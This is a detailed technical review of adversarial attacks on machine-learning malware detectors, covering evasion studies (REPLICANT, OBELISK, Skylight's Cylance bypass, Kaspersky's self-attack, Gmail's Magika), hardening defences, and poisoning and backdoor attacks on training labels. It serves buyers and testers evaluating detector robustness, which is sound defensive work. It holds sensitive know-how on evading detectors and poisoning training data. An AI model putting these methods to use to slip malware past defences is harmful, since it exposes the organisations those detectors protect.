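McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained a software agent to evade detectors in the label-only case. The attacker first builds a substitute detector from separate data and trains the agent against it. At each step, the agent either adds a piece of code from a harmless app to the malicious one or submits the altered app for a verdict. It gains a large reward for evading the detector and loses a point for each addition and each failed submission, so it learns both what to add and when to submit. The attacker then uses the trained agent against the real target, with at most 20 queries per app.

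The team combined seven Android detector designs, three sets of features and two training periods into 42 detectors, then used each as both substitute and target, giving 1,764 pairings. REPLICANT evaded the target 78.8% of the time on average, with 7.4 queries per app. Its success rate was 96.6% when the substitute had the same design, features and training period as the target, and 73.0% when all three differed. Keeping the model's design secret therefore gave these detectors little protection.

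Random choices succeeded 59.4% of the time with the same additions and query limit, so learning accounts for 19.4 percentage points of the average result. The difference varied greatly between detectors. Against the DRMD detector, with a matching substitute, random choices succeeded 16.8% of the time and REPLICANT 90.2%. A tester who tried only random changes would have judged DRMD the most robust of the seven detectors.

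Replaying ready-made files also makes a detector look stronger than it is. When the team submitted apps that had evaded the substitute to the target unchanged, only 43.3% evaded the target too. On this evidence, a comparison that gives every product the same altered files may find little more than half of the evasions that an attacker could achieve by adapting to each product.

The results also depended on the malware in the test. REPLICANT's success rate rose to 94.1% on a version of the dataset that required four antivirus engines, instead of two, to agree that an app was malicious. It rose to 89.4% on malware from two years after the detectors' training period and to 95.4% on malware from three years after. The team counted only malware that the detectors caught before it was altered, so even when a detector still catches newer malware despite concept drift, that malware is easier to alter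 to evade it. A test on a freshly updated product may therefore overstate how well the product protects customers who update late.

These figures probably overstate how often REPLICANT would produce working malware. The team calculated each addition's known effect on the features but did not run the altered apps. The additions come from earlier research on transplanting code, including Pierazzi and colleagues' work. Scano and colleagues found that transplanted code often disturbs an app's behaviour. The comparison between attacks is more reliable than the 78.8% figure, because every attack used the same additions.

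### From one model to a commercial product

Evasion rates usually fall when researchers move from an open model to a commercial product. Kozák and colleagues trained their AMG attack against EMBER, an open model, and it evaded that detector about half the time. When they reused it on other targets, it evaded leading antivirus products only about 2% of the time and MalConv, another open model, only 11.41% of the time. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the target, rather than from the new target being a commercial product.

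MAB-Malware did better on commercial engines because it searched for evasions against each one. Kozák and colleagues give its success rates as 74.4% on EMBER, 97.7% on MalConv and up to 48.3% on commercial antivirus. Jurečková and colleagues cite a study that chained two generators and evaded leading products at most 15.9% of the time. MalwareTotal's results against two commercial products, given earlier, were far higher. These results vary too much for anyone to estimate a product's resistance by lowering the evasion rates on open models by a standard amount.

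Altered malware may evade a product partly for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 27% of the engines flagged each app. They then gave the apps a new digital signature, which changes the hash but not the code, and the average fell to 22%. After the full attack, which used only ten queries per app, it was 13%. More than a third of the total drop came from re-signing, which should affect only engines that rely on exact copies or known signers. Without a separate test of the re-signed apps, the tester would have attributed the whole drop to the attack on the code.

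### Attacking every layer

A tester who attacks one model can't tell how a product's other layers would respond, so Ponte and colleagues attacked all of OBELISK, their layered detector. Its first layer has 236 malware signatures and a list of 2,648 known harmless files. The team kept only signatures that raised no false alarms on the training data. A static model uses decision trees and the EMBER features. The last layer runs the program in an emulator that imitates Windows, and a neural network called Nebula scores the program's recorded behaviour.

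The team compared 37 versions of the system. In the standard version, the static model can block a file but can't clear it. In the other 36, the two cut-offs described earlier let it clear files too. The team tried twelve values of δ, the cut-off for clearing a file, from 0.01% to about 3.7%. For some versions, they also trained the later layers only on files that the earlier layers could not settle.

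The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. At that speed, an organisation that checks 10 million files a day would need more than 460 emulators running continuously. Preparing the training data was also slow, at about eight seconds per emulation. The version that was fastest to train seems the best choice if judged only on ordinary malware, because it used as few as 3,373 behaviour records instead of 67,611 and still detected about 96% of that malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

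The team then attacked all 37 versions with 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types. The attacks added content from harmless programs or extra bytes at the end of the file, and each search used up to 500 queries per file. The team tested four levels of attacker knowledge and counted an attack as successful if any of its variants got through. In the standard version, how much the signature layer contributed depended on whether the attacker knew the signatures.

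| What the attacker knows | What the attacker practises on | Share of attacks stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the system | A substitute static model | about 75% |
| The signatures | The signatures and a substitute model | about 25% |
| The static model | The system's own static model | about 75% |
| The signatures and the static model | Both of the system's own layers | about 25% |

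Signatures, the oldest technique in the system, stopped most attacks as long as they stayed secret. Some of the harmless content the attacks inserted happened to match a signature, and an attacker who knew the signatures could leave that content out. A test of the static model alone would not measure this protection. But vendors often install signatures on customers' computers, so buyers can't count on them staying secret.

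The standard version was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker, and the versions with the most filtering in training were the least robust. At the highest value of δ, an attacker who got the static model's estimate below 3.7% evaded the whole system, because the file never reached the emulator. The emulator would have added little in the fastest-trained version anyway, because that version's behaviour model had so few training records that it stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two layers.

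Intermediate settings of δ offered a better compromise. At about 0.3%, the version with filtering throughout was still much faster than the standard version and detected less than 10% fewer attacks on average. Ponte and colleagues recommend this setting when neither speed nor security is clearly the priority, and the standard version when customers can wait several seconds for each verdict. That delay is usually acceptable for an email gateway but may be too long for a scanner that checks every program before it opens.

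Even failed attacks slowed the system down. The extra content made files larger and slower to analyse, and files that the static model neither blocked nor cleared went to the emulator. An attacker might be able to overload the last layer by sending enough altered files, a possibility the team plans to study. A tester should therefore record the product's response time as well as its verdicts during an evasion test.

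OBELISK is probably less robust than measured. The team attacked the first two layers and then submitted the resulting files to the full system, because waiting for the emulator after every query would have taken too long. An attacker with more time could adapt to all three layers. The team did not try to disguise a program's behaviour or test packing separately, and it left out files that the emulator couldn't process. A commercial product has to give a verdict on those files too, and attackers can look for ways to make more of them.

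## How deployed products were evaded and how detectors are hardened

In two well-documented cases, researchers got malware past a deployed machine-learning product. A small Australian company did this to Cylance's antivirus in 2019, and Google researchers did it to Gmail in a study published in 2025. Both vendors then changed their models.

### Cylance and the video game

Cylance, the company in the 2017 dispute over test files, sold an antivirus product, PROTECT, that relied mainly on a neural network. BlackBerry bought the company in 2019 for $1.4 billion. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the model examined about 4 million features of each file, and Cylance had trained it on about a billion files. The model scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless) and wrote the score to a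 log that customers could read.

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, obtained a copy of Cylance's product and reverse-engineered it to see how it scored files. They found that Cylance had whitelisted certain families of legitimate programs, apparently because the model kept raising false alarms on them. The model was strongly biased towards text strings from one of these programs, a popular online game. When Skylight added those strings to malware, they usually outweighed every sign that the file was malicious. The score of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from −799 to 998.

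Skylight then added the same strings to 384 malicious files from public collections, and about 84% got past the product. It also ran malicious files on a virtual machine with PROTECT switched on, and the product did not detect them as they ran. The whole project took about a week, including the write-up, Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity for its article *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

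*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, gives success rates of about 85% from Skylight's tests and 50% from Cylance's internal tests. With 384 files, chance would move Skylight's figure by only about four percentage points either way, so the two companies must have used different files, changes or definitions of success. The Center thought the attack was easy at either rate, since even an unskilled attacker could add text to a program.

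BlackBerry (2019) also disputed Skylight's description of its method as "universal", saying that the method got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The method did fail on some files, but one set of strings worked on most malware without tailoring, which is what a buyer would fear from a "universal" bypass. Skylight's live test also suggests that the other components did not make up for the model's mistake.

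Skylight published its findings on 18 July without telling Cylance first. Ashkenazy said he and Zini did not consider the problem a software vulnerability. They kept the game's name secret and later gave Cylance the technical details. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure "completely irresponsible". Cylance's customers remained exposed until the fix arrived, whether or not the flaw counted as a vulnerability. Withholding the strings gave customers some protection, but anyone with a copy of the product could have found the strings again in a week.

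BlackBerry announced a fix on 21 July. The fix added checks for tampered features, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop Skylight's strings from working, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers evade the model.

Ashkenazy pointed out that the bias towards games existed to prevent false alarms, so removing it could bring them back. BlackBerry's announcement gives no false-positive rate for the repaired model. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs had altered common malware with Skylight's technique and some other techniques, and that the new version had caught every file. BlackBerry commissioned the test. It did not say how many files were included, so readers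 can't use the 3/*n* rule to put an upper limit on the miss rate.

### Kaspersky attacks a copy of its own model

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky ran a similar exercise on itself in 2021. Its researchers built a neural network that resembled the one in its product and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. At a threshold that flagged one harmless file in 100,000, the model detected about 60% of the test malware.

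With full knowledge of the model, the researchers removed about 89% of those detections. Changing only the features that record text strings removed 80%, and changing only the statistics of added sections removed 73%. These figures are upper limits because the researchers changed feature values, which they kept plausible for a real file, but did not build altered programs.

A second attack assumed that the model ran in Kaspersky's cloud, while the software that calculated its features ran on customers' computers. The researchers trained substitute models on the product's verdicts and used them to make a transfer attack. It worked about as well as the first attack but took more steps. Moving a model to the cloud therefore gives limited protection if attackers can still study its features on their own machines.

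Unlike Skylight, Kaspersky's researchers found no single addition that worked on most files. The best one removed only 17% of detections, and a set of several removed 25% to 30%. Changes tailored to each file could mislead their model, but it lacked the one strong bias that Cylance's model had. A tester should look for both weaknesses, since an attacker who finds a universal addition can reuse it on any malware with almost no extra work.

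Kaspersky says that misleading the model would not by itself get malware past its products, which also use behaviour records, hand-written rules and human analysts. That is plausible, but the researchers did not attack the complete product.

### The file that Gmail sent to the wrong scanner

The Gmail attack targeted a part of the system other than the malware detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail checks attachments in three stages. First, a fast check looks for known signatures. Software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Only the specialised scanner examines the file closely.

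Magika is a small neural network that identifies file types. Google credited it with an 11% increase in the number of files that specialised document scanners could check. But Magika's designers acknowledged that they had not built it to resist attack. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file would go to a scanner not designed to find PDF malware, and the attacker would not have to defeat the PDF scanner.

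Google had released Magika as open source, including the trained model's parameters. The researchers suspected that Gmail used the same parameters, and the results of test files they sent through Gmail supported this. They could therefore make a white-box attack on part of a private system.

Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, from its beginning, middle and end, so changing a few well-chosen bytes can mislead it. Researchers tested ten files of each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When the altered files did not have to work, changing five bytes misled Magika about 90% of the time. For seven common formats, the researchers also tried changing only bytes that don't affect what a file does. Changing thirteen of these bytes misled Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

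These rates apply to Magika, and there is much less evidence about Gmail as a whole. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent one altered malicious PDF to an account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus products missed, so that the signature check would not stop it. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail sends any file named as a PDF to its PDF scanner, whatever Magika decides. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have had to restore the extension first. The test shows that the attack can work from end to end, but one file is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

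### The key that Gmail keeps secret

Because Magika was already public, the researchers then looked for a way to defend Gmail with a private version that attackers could not imitate. They assumed that an attacker would know the design and training method, and could train substitute models on similar data.

The simplest defense was to train a private version of the same model from a different random starting point. When attackers changed ten bytes, an attack built on one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% against the public model. But attackers could raise the success rate again by training several substitutes and looking for changes that misled all of them. Changing the model's architecture had the same weakness, as did training the public and private versions to respond differently to small changes.

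Next, the team slightly changed where in the file the private model read its bytes, and kept those locations secret. This worked well against an attacker with one substitute model. An attacker who trained thousands of substitutes, each based on a different guess at the locations, could raise the attack's success rate above 90%. Sending test files to the real system and observing its outputs narrowed the guesses and reduced the work the attack required.

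The defence that Gmail adopted uses a secret key with far too many possible values to guess. Before the private model processes a file, the software splits the selected bytes into blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with the key, using a weakened form of the encryption standard AES that applies the scrambling step once instead of many times. Changing one byte can alter other bytes in its block, and an attacker without the key cannot predict the result.

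The model can still learn from scrambled data because the same block always produces the same scrambled block. For example, a header that many PDFs share will look the same in each of them after scrambling. Using more rounds of scrambling, or making each scrambled block depend on the one before, made the model noticeably less accurate. One round added less than a microsecond per file.

To test the defence, the team trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that misled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack on the private model succeeded only about 20% of the time.

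This is not directly comparable with the original 13 bytes and 90%, because the first attacker had the production model and the second did not. Some of the improvement comes from no longer publishing the parameters Gmail uses. The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, and Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats allow more than 1,000 free changes near the beginning of the file. They acknowledge that enough changes, even random ones, can mislead the defended model.

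The defence depends on keeping both the key and the private model's parameters secret, though attackers may know everything else, including the scrambling method. Assuming this secrecy is reasonable for a model that runs only on Google's servers, but not for antivirus software on a customer's laptop, where a determined attacker could extract the key along with the model.

### Whether real attackers do this

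Researchers, not criminals, carried out the attacks on Cylance and Gmail, and many specialists think that is typical. The title of a 2023 paper by university and industry researchers, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", means that criminals don't use a model's internals to calculate the changes they make to evade detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports finding no attacker who had done so.

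*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public list that MITRE maintains. It points out that academics carried out some of these without malice, and that it is unclear who would want to repeat them. It recommends managing the risk through the design of the whole system, which often costs less than making the model robust.

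The case that gradient-based attacks are impractical is strongest for network detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't obtain such a detector's gradients and have no easy way to query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The most practical attacks make simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

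File scanners are more exposed. Skylight could install PROTECT on its own machine, test as many files as it liked, and read each file's score in a log. Magika's parameters were free to download.

The Cylance case also shows that attackers can evade a detector without gradients. Skylight found its strings by studying the product and noticing the whitelist. Even if the sceptics are right about gradients, a product with a similar bias would still be easy to evade. Nasr and colleagues expect that someone attacking Magika could replace the gradient calculation with random trial and error, keeping whatever works best.

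The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators who find malware that got past a product can rarely tell whether its author calculated the changes, guessed them or was lucky. A buyer should therefore give little weight to whether a test used gradients, and more to how much time and access the testers needed and whether a criminal could get the same. By that standard, Skylight's attack, which took a week of work, is more worrying than one that requires the vendor's private model.

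### Removing fragile features

The most direct defence is to remove the features that attackers can change most easily, as BlackBerry did. This fixes a known weakness quickly without slowing the product down. But such features are often useful on ordinary files, so removing them may reduce detection or increase false alarms. BlackBerry did not publish data on either effect.

Kaspersky's results suggest that removing string features may help only a little. Strings were the most fragile features in its model, yet an attack that didn't change them still removed 73% of detections. A model retrained without strings might rely more heavily on the remaining features. After such a fix, testers should therefore repeat the original attack and also attack the remaining features.

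### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers alter malware to evade their own model while training it, then add the altered malware to the training data, labelled as malicious. The model learns to recognise malware despite those changes, but it may not recognise malware changed in other ways.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested this on a detector that its developers update every month to keep up with concept drift. The detector converts a Windows program into an image and classifies the image. Each update combines malware from March to May 2024 with 500 labelled files from the latest month.

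The team tried two attacks. The first used full knowledge of the model to make small changes throughout the image, with no guarantee that any working program would produce the altered image. The second, MalGuise, used only the detector's score and altered the program itself in ways designed to preserve its behaviour. The table shows averages over five monthly tests, at false-positive rates from 0.5% to 2%. For the image attack, it shows the stronger of two versions.

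| Altered malware used in training | Image attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small image changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Larger image changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise files from the latest month | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise files from all the training data | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

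Training on one attack gave little or no protection against the other. Even within the image attack, small changes succeeded only 3.2% of the time against the model trained on them, but larger changes usually succeeded. A vendor that reports 97% resistance after adversarial training may have tested only the attack used in training.

MalGuise has its lowest success rate against the version in the last row because that version detects so little malware to begin with, which also makes it the worst choice for a customer. Multiplying each version's detection rate by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough estimate of how much MalGuise-altered malware it would catch: about 61% with no defence, 66% with training on the latest month's MalGuise files, and only 30% with training on all of them.

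That estimate is rough because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their models detected before any changes. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it leaves out malware that was harder to detect and may have been easier to disguise. The 12.9% in the first row is also due more to this detector than to MalGuise, which evaded another model, MalConv, more than 90% of the time in the team's own check.

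Nasr and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Magika. Training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes brought it below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

A vendor can also retrain its detector on evasive malware that attackers have already used. Herzog and colleagues simulated this with Android detectors. Each month, analysts labelled 400 apps that the detectors were uncertain about, including some altered malware, and the detectors learned from the labels. The success rate of a white-box attack on one detector, DRMD, fell from 100% to 26%, but DREBIN remained completely vulnerable. This kind of retraining can therefore help some models a great deal, but a vendor needs to show that it helps its own model.

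### Models that ignore reassuring content

Skylight's attack and many of the attacks in the previous section work by adding harmless-looking content. A monotone model stops them because adding features to a file can raise its score but never lower it. A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights.

The drawback is that signs of legitimacy can no longer offset a harmless program's suspicious features, so the model tends to raise more false alarms or miss more malware. In earlier research on Windows programs, this approach reduced the detection rate by about 13%.

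Herzog and colleagues designed an Android detector called MalSets to reduce that cost. A language tool converts each text feature of an app into numbers, and a small neural network then rates the feature on 200 learned scales. For each scale, MalSets keeps only the highest rating that any feature received, and it combines these into a score:

*f*(*S*) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ × *r*ⱼ(*S*), with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0

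Here *S* is the set of features in the app, *r*ⱼ(*S*) is the highest rating on scale *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that scale and *b* is a constant. If an attacker adds a set of features *A*, the highest rating on each scale either stays the same or rises. Since no weight is negative, *f*(*S* ∪ *A*) can't be lower than *f*(*S*), even if the attacker knows every parameter.

Keeping only the maximum stops added features from cancelling out a malicious one, but it isn't enough without the rule on weights. A version of MalSets without that rule lost 96.5% of its detections to a white-box attack.

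The team trained the detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. None of five attacks got a detected app past MalSets, although each attack could make up to 100 additions. On unaltered apps, MalSets had an F1 score of 0.384, compared with 0.481 for the version without the monotonicity rule. Older monotone designs lost more of their F1 score. For example, a standard model made of decision trees fell from 0.381 to 0.239 when the team made it monotone.

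Whether the protection justifies a lower score on unaltered malware depends on how much malware attackers alter. When they altered all of it, and monthly retraining included some of the altered apps, the unrestricted version's score fell to 0.367. It fell to 0.303 when attackers pushed their apps' scores far enough that analysts were unlikely to select them for labelling. MalSets stayed at 0.384. MalSets was therefore somewhat better than the unrestricted version when all the malware was altered, and clearly worse when none was. Few buyers know how much of the malware they face has been altered. One option is to use a monotone model as a second layer to catch altered files that the more accurate model has passed.

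The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who hides or removes malicious features, for example by packing the program, can still lower the score. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to detectors of Windows malware, whose features often include statistics about the whole file, because adding content can lower some of those statistics.

### Certified smoothing

Smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. In one version, the detector divides a file into pieces, classifies each piece separately and takes a majority vote. If it classifies 70 of 100 pieces as malicious, an attacker who can alter only 19 pieces must leave at least 51 classified as malicious, so the verdict cannot change. In another version, the detector classifies many copies of the file with random parts missing and uses the votes to calculate how large a change the verdict can withstand.

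Such a certificate holds against every attack within its limit, including attacks not yet invented. But Herzog and colleagues note that it covers only edits up to a certain size, and malware authors seldom have to keep their changes small. Judging many pieces or copies also takes more computing time than judging a file once, and each piece gives the model less information than the whole file. A vendor that advertises certified robustness should say how large a change the certificate covers and for what share of detected malware it holds.

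### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that a change which misleads one will not mislead the others. This works only if the models have different weaknesses. Cylance's product already used an ensemble, according to the CERT Coordination Center, and the game strings still got most malware past it. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study routinely found changes that misled many similar models at once.

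Li and colleagues suggest combining one model trained against the image attack with another trained against MalGuise, and flagging a file if either model does, but they have not tested this. An attacker would have to evade both models with the same file, which should be harder. False alarms would also increase, since two models that each flag 1% of harmless files could together flag up to 2%. Raising their thresholds to compensate would lose some of the extra detections.

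Kaspersky tried a related idea, scoring each file several times with random parts of the network switched off. The scores of altered malware varied more than those of the original malware. At one setting, the method flagged half of the altered files and about 10% of the originals. Flagging the originals does no harm, since they are malware too, but a buyer would also need to know how many harmless files the method flags, which Kaspersky did not report. The same study also tried training a new model on the first model's scores and adding random noise to the training data, but neither worked.

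### Limits on queries

A vendor can make black-box attacks harder by limiting how many files each account may submit, returning a verdict without a score, or looking for customers who keep submitting slightly different versions of one file.

Nasr and colleagues name repeated queries as a remaining risk to Gmail but do not measure how well limiting them would work. The evidence from other attacks is mixed. As Li and colleagues configured it, MalGuise could try up to about 240 versions of each file and needed a score for every one, so strictly limiting queries or hiding the scores should hinder it. REPLICANT, the learned attack described in the previous section, needed only verdicts and averaged 7.4 queries per app. A limit low enough to stop it would also affect ordinary customers, such as software developers, who may scan many similar versions of a program in a day.

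A limit on the number of files tested also works only where the vendor controls the detector's answers. If the complete detector runs on a customer's computer, an attacker can disconnect the computer from the internet and test as many files as time allows. The vendor can still hide the scores. Skylight could see in Cylance's log how far each attempt had moved the score, which a verdict alone would not have shown.

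### Checking a hardening claim

Repeating the attack that led to a fix is a necessary test but an easy one to pass, because the vendor knew exactly what it had to stop. A more demanding test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues' experiments show why. Hiding where the model read its bytes looked effective until the attackers trained substitutes with the same trick. A buyer can ask the vendor, or an independent tester, to proceed as follows:

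1. Write down what must stay secret, such as a key, and where the product stores it. If it is on customers' computers, give it to the testers.
2. Give the testers everything else, including the design of the defence and the method of training.
3. Let them train their own substitutes with the same defence, and choose a new attack aimed at its weakest point.
4. Include at least one attack of a different kind from those the vendor used in training.
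5. Increase the number of changes and queries until the attack succeeds or the testers run out of time.
6. Attack the old and new versions with the same malware, at the same false-positive rate, using files that both versions detect before any changes.
7. Report how much unaltered malware and how many harmless files each version flags.

Step 5 helps expose a faulty test. If the success rate stays at zero however much the testers are allowed to change, either the defence is proven to resist the attack, as MalSets is for additions, or the attack isn't working properly. The testers can check whether the attack works by running it on the undefended version, where it should succeed.

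Step 7 identifies a product that has become harder to evade only because it detects less. Suppose the old version flags 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and an attacker alters those 900 and gets 450 past it. The new version flags 600, and the attacker gets 120 of those past it. The vendor can truthfully say that the success rate of attacks has fallen from 50% to 20%. Yet the new version catches only 30 more altered files than the old one (480 rather than 450), and it misses 300 more unaltered files.

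## Checking training data and labels for poisoning

Vendors retrain their detectors on new files to keep up with attackers, and some of those files come from attackers. The evasion tests described so far may not detect poisoned training data, because a detector trained on it can perform normally on everything except the files the attacker wants it to misclassify. A buyer therefore also needs to know how the vendor collects and labels its data.

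### Where outsiders can reach the data

A commercial malware detector may need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Vendors take most of these files from shared platforms and may add a smaller set they have vetted themselves. Outsiders can influence every common source to some degree.

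| Source | What it supplies | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer telemetry | Files, and reports of where they appear | Install the product and send false reports |
| Shared malware feeds | Files | Upload files |
| Other engines' verdicts | Labels | Alter a file until the engines change their verdicts |
| User reports | Labels such as "not spam" | Send reports from many accounts |
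| Analysts' corrections | Labels for difficult files | Deceive the analyst |

Shared feeds are the easiest for an attacker to reach, since a single upload to VirusTotal can supply both a file and its label. Telemetry takes more effort. Batchelder and Jia (2013), two Microsoft researchers, warned in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that false telemetry could corrupt a file's reputation. They looked for false telemetry in reports sent through Tor, a network that hides the sender's location, and found none. Analysts' corrections are probably the hardest to corrupt, but analysts see only a small share of the files.

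### Lowering accuracy in general

A model trained on enough wrong labels will learn to treat ordinary features as signs of malware. The vendor then has to either accept more false alarms or raise the detection threshold and miss more attacks.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, showed how an outsider can produce wrong labels without breaking into anything. They took harmless Android apps and hid in each one a tiny, inactive file that antivirus engines already recognised as malicious. VirusTotal's engines flagged all 160 altered apps that the team uploaded, and on average 13 of 62 engines flagged each one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which the team had repackaged without the file. Common Android detectors ignore the part of the app where the file was hidden, so in their training data each altered app would look like an ordinary app labelled as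 malware.

The team simulated the effect on a training set of about 32,000 apps. When 1% of them were harmless apps labeled as malicious, a neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A model made of decision trees fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%, less than its normal variation between runs, and still detected 71.8% when 20% of the training set was mislabeled this way. Lan and colleagues describe the effect of 1% poisoning as a denial of service, which overstates the effect on the decision trees. Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is also the easiest kind for a vendor to notice.

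### Backdoors

Severi and colleagues designed a backdoor attack for attackers who can't control labels. The attacker adds a hidden pattern, called a trigger, to harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs harmless, and a model trained on the programs learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware. Cylance's model had a similar weakness, though nobody had planted it. The model was biased towards treating files as harmless if they contained strings from a video game.

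The team tested the attack on EMBER's 600,000 training files. The trigger was a set of particular values for eight of the 2,351 features. When 6,000 of the training files (1%) contained the trigger, the model detected less than 3% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

That version of the attack assumes that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. The team's software could reliably change only 17 features in real programs. With triggers limited to those features, one version of the attack still reduced detection of triggered malware to about 56%. When the team ran triggered malware in a sandbox, 61% to 66% of the files still behaved maliciously.

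The attacker must also know which features the model uses and supply many files. Poisoning 1% of a vendor's 100 million training files would take a million files. The attack is more practical against a company that trains on a small public dataset.

### Errors on chosen files

An attacker needs far fewer files to make a detector flag one harmless program, such as a competitor's product. The attacker makes slightly different copies of the program and gets engines to label them malicious, so that a model trained on them learns to treat similar files as malware. Lan and colleagues simulated this attack by altering apps' features, without building working copies. Five altered copies of the TikTok app, 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make three models flag the original at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. At a stricter threshold, with a 0.1% rate, even 50 copies worked only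 about half the time on the most vulnerable model.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, did the same for Windows programs and also reversed the attack, so that a model would accept a chosen piece of malware as benign. They found the few bytes that determined an antivirus engine's verdict. Changing those bytes flipped the engine's label but left the file almost unchanged to a learned model.

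The team took its labels from 13 antivirus engines and trained eight detectors of different designs. With 100 poisoned copies per target, the detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the 60 target files, while their average F1 score on ordinary files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%.

The paper's figure of 0.06% of the training data is the amount of poison for one target. The copies for all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. The attack also works without that larger total. In separate tests with a single target, 100 copies misled all eight detectors, both for a well-known ransomware program and for the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus.

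The training set had about 169,000 files, and the team did not test a set as large as a vendor's. Because the copies closely resemble the target and few other files do, the number of copies may matter more than their share of the data.

### Altered malware with the wrong labels

Košťál and Jureček studied what happens when a vendor trains on malware already altered to evade detection. They ran five malware-altering programs, one in two configurations, on their two collections of real malware. For each original file, they kept at most one altered version, chosen mainly for its low EMBER score. This produced 44,347 altered files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type.

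EMBER flagged 18,750 of the original files in the family collection, and 98.35% of those had an altered version that got past it. In the type collection, it flagged 25,204 originals, and 92.20% of those had an altered version that got past it. These rates count a file as a success for the attacker if any of up to six attempts worked, and the researchers did not check that the altered files still ran properly. EMBER also flagged 3,001 altered files in the family collection whose originals it had passed.

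Stronger detectors were much harder to evade. Few altered files got past EMBER2024, and most of ten leading antivirus engines on VirusTotal also resisted well. Some other engines on VirusTotal were easy to evade.

For the poisoning experiment, Košťál and Jureček trained new models with EMBER's design on data that included altered malware. They varied the altered malware's share of the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and the fraction of that malware wrongly labelled harmless (τ) from 0 to 1. This gave 99 models for each collection.

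Before poisoning, the family model let through 26.1% of the altered malware in the test. When mislabelled altered malware made up 0.5% of its training data, it let through 92.8%. Its F1 score on the ordinary test files was 0.9960 in both cases, so a vendor that checked only this score would have missed the poisoning.

The same malware-altering programs produced both the poison and the test malware. The model had probably learned to treat the changes these programs typically make as a sign of a harmless file, which would make the attack close to a backdoor.

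The size of the increase is poor evidence about commercial products, because the model was weak to begin with. It was trained on only 17 malware families and detected just 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. The malware in the type collection was more varied, but the model trained on it already let through 72.9% of the altered files before any poisoning.

### How much control attackers have over labels

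The jump to 92.8% requires every altered file to have the wrong label. With correct labels (τ = 0), the same files made both models better at detecting altered malware, as adversarial training does. The family model also improved at τ = 0.1 but got worse from 0.2 upwards, while the type model still improved at 0.2. An attacker therefore needs the vendor's source of labels to mislabel a substantial share of the altered malware.

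Yang and colleagues' uploads to VirusTotal suggest that it is difficult to get a malicious file labelled benign when the label depends on many engines. They changed 30 malicious files, which reduced the average number of engines that flagged each one from 52.4 to 29.4. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five engines detect it, so a file with 29 detections would still get the correct label and help the model.

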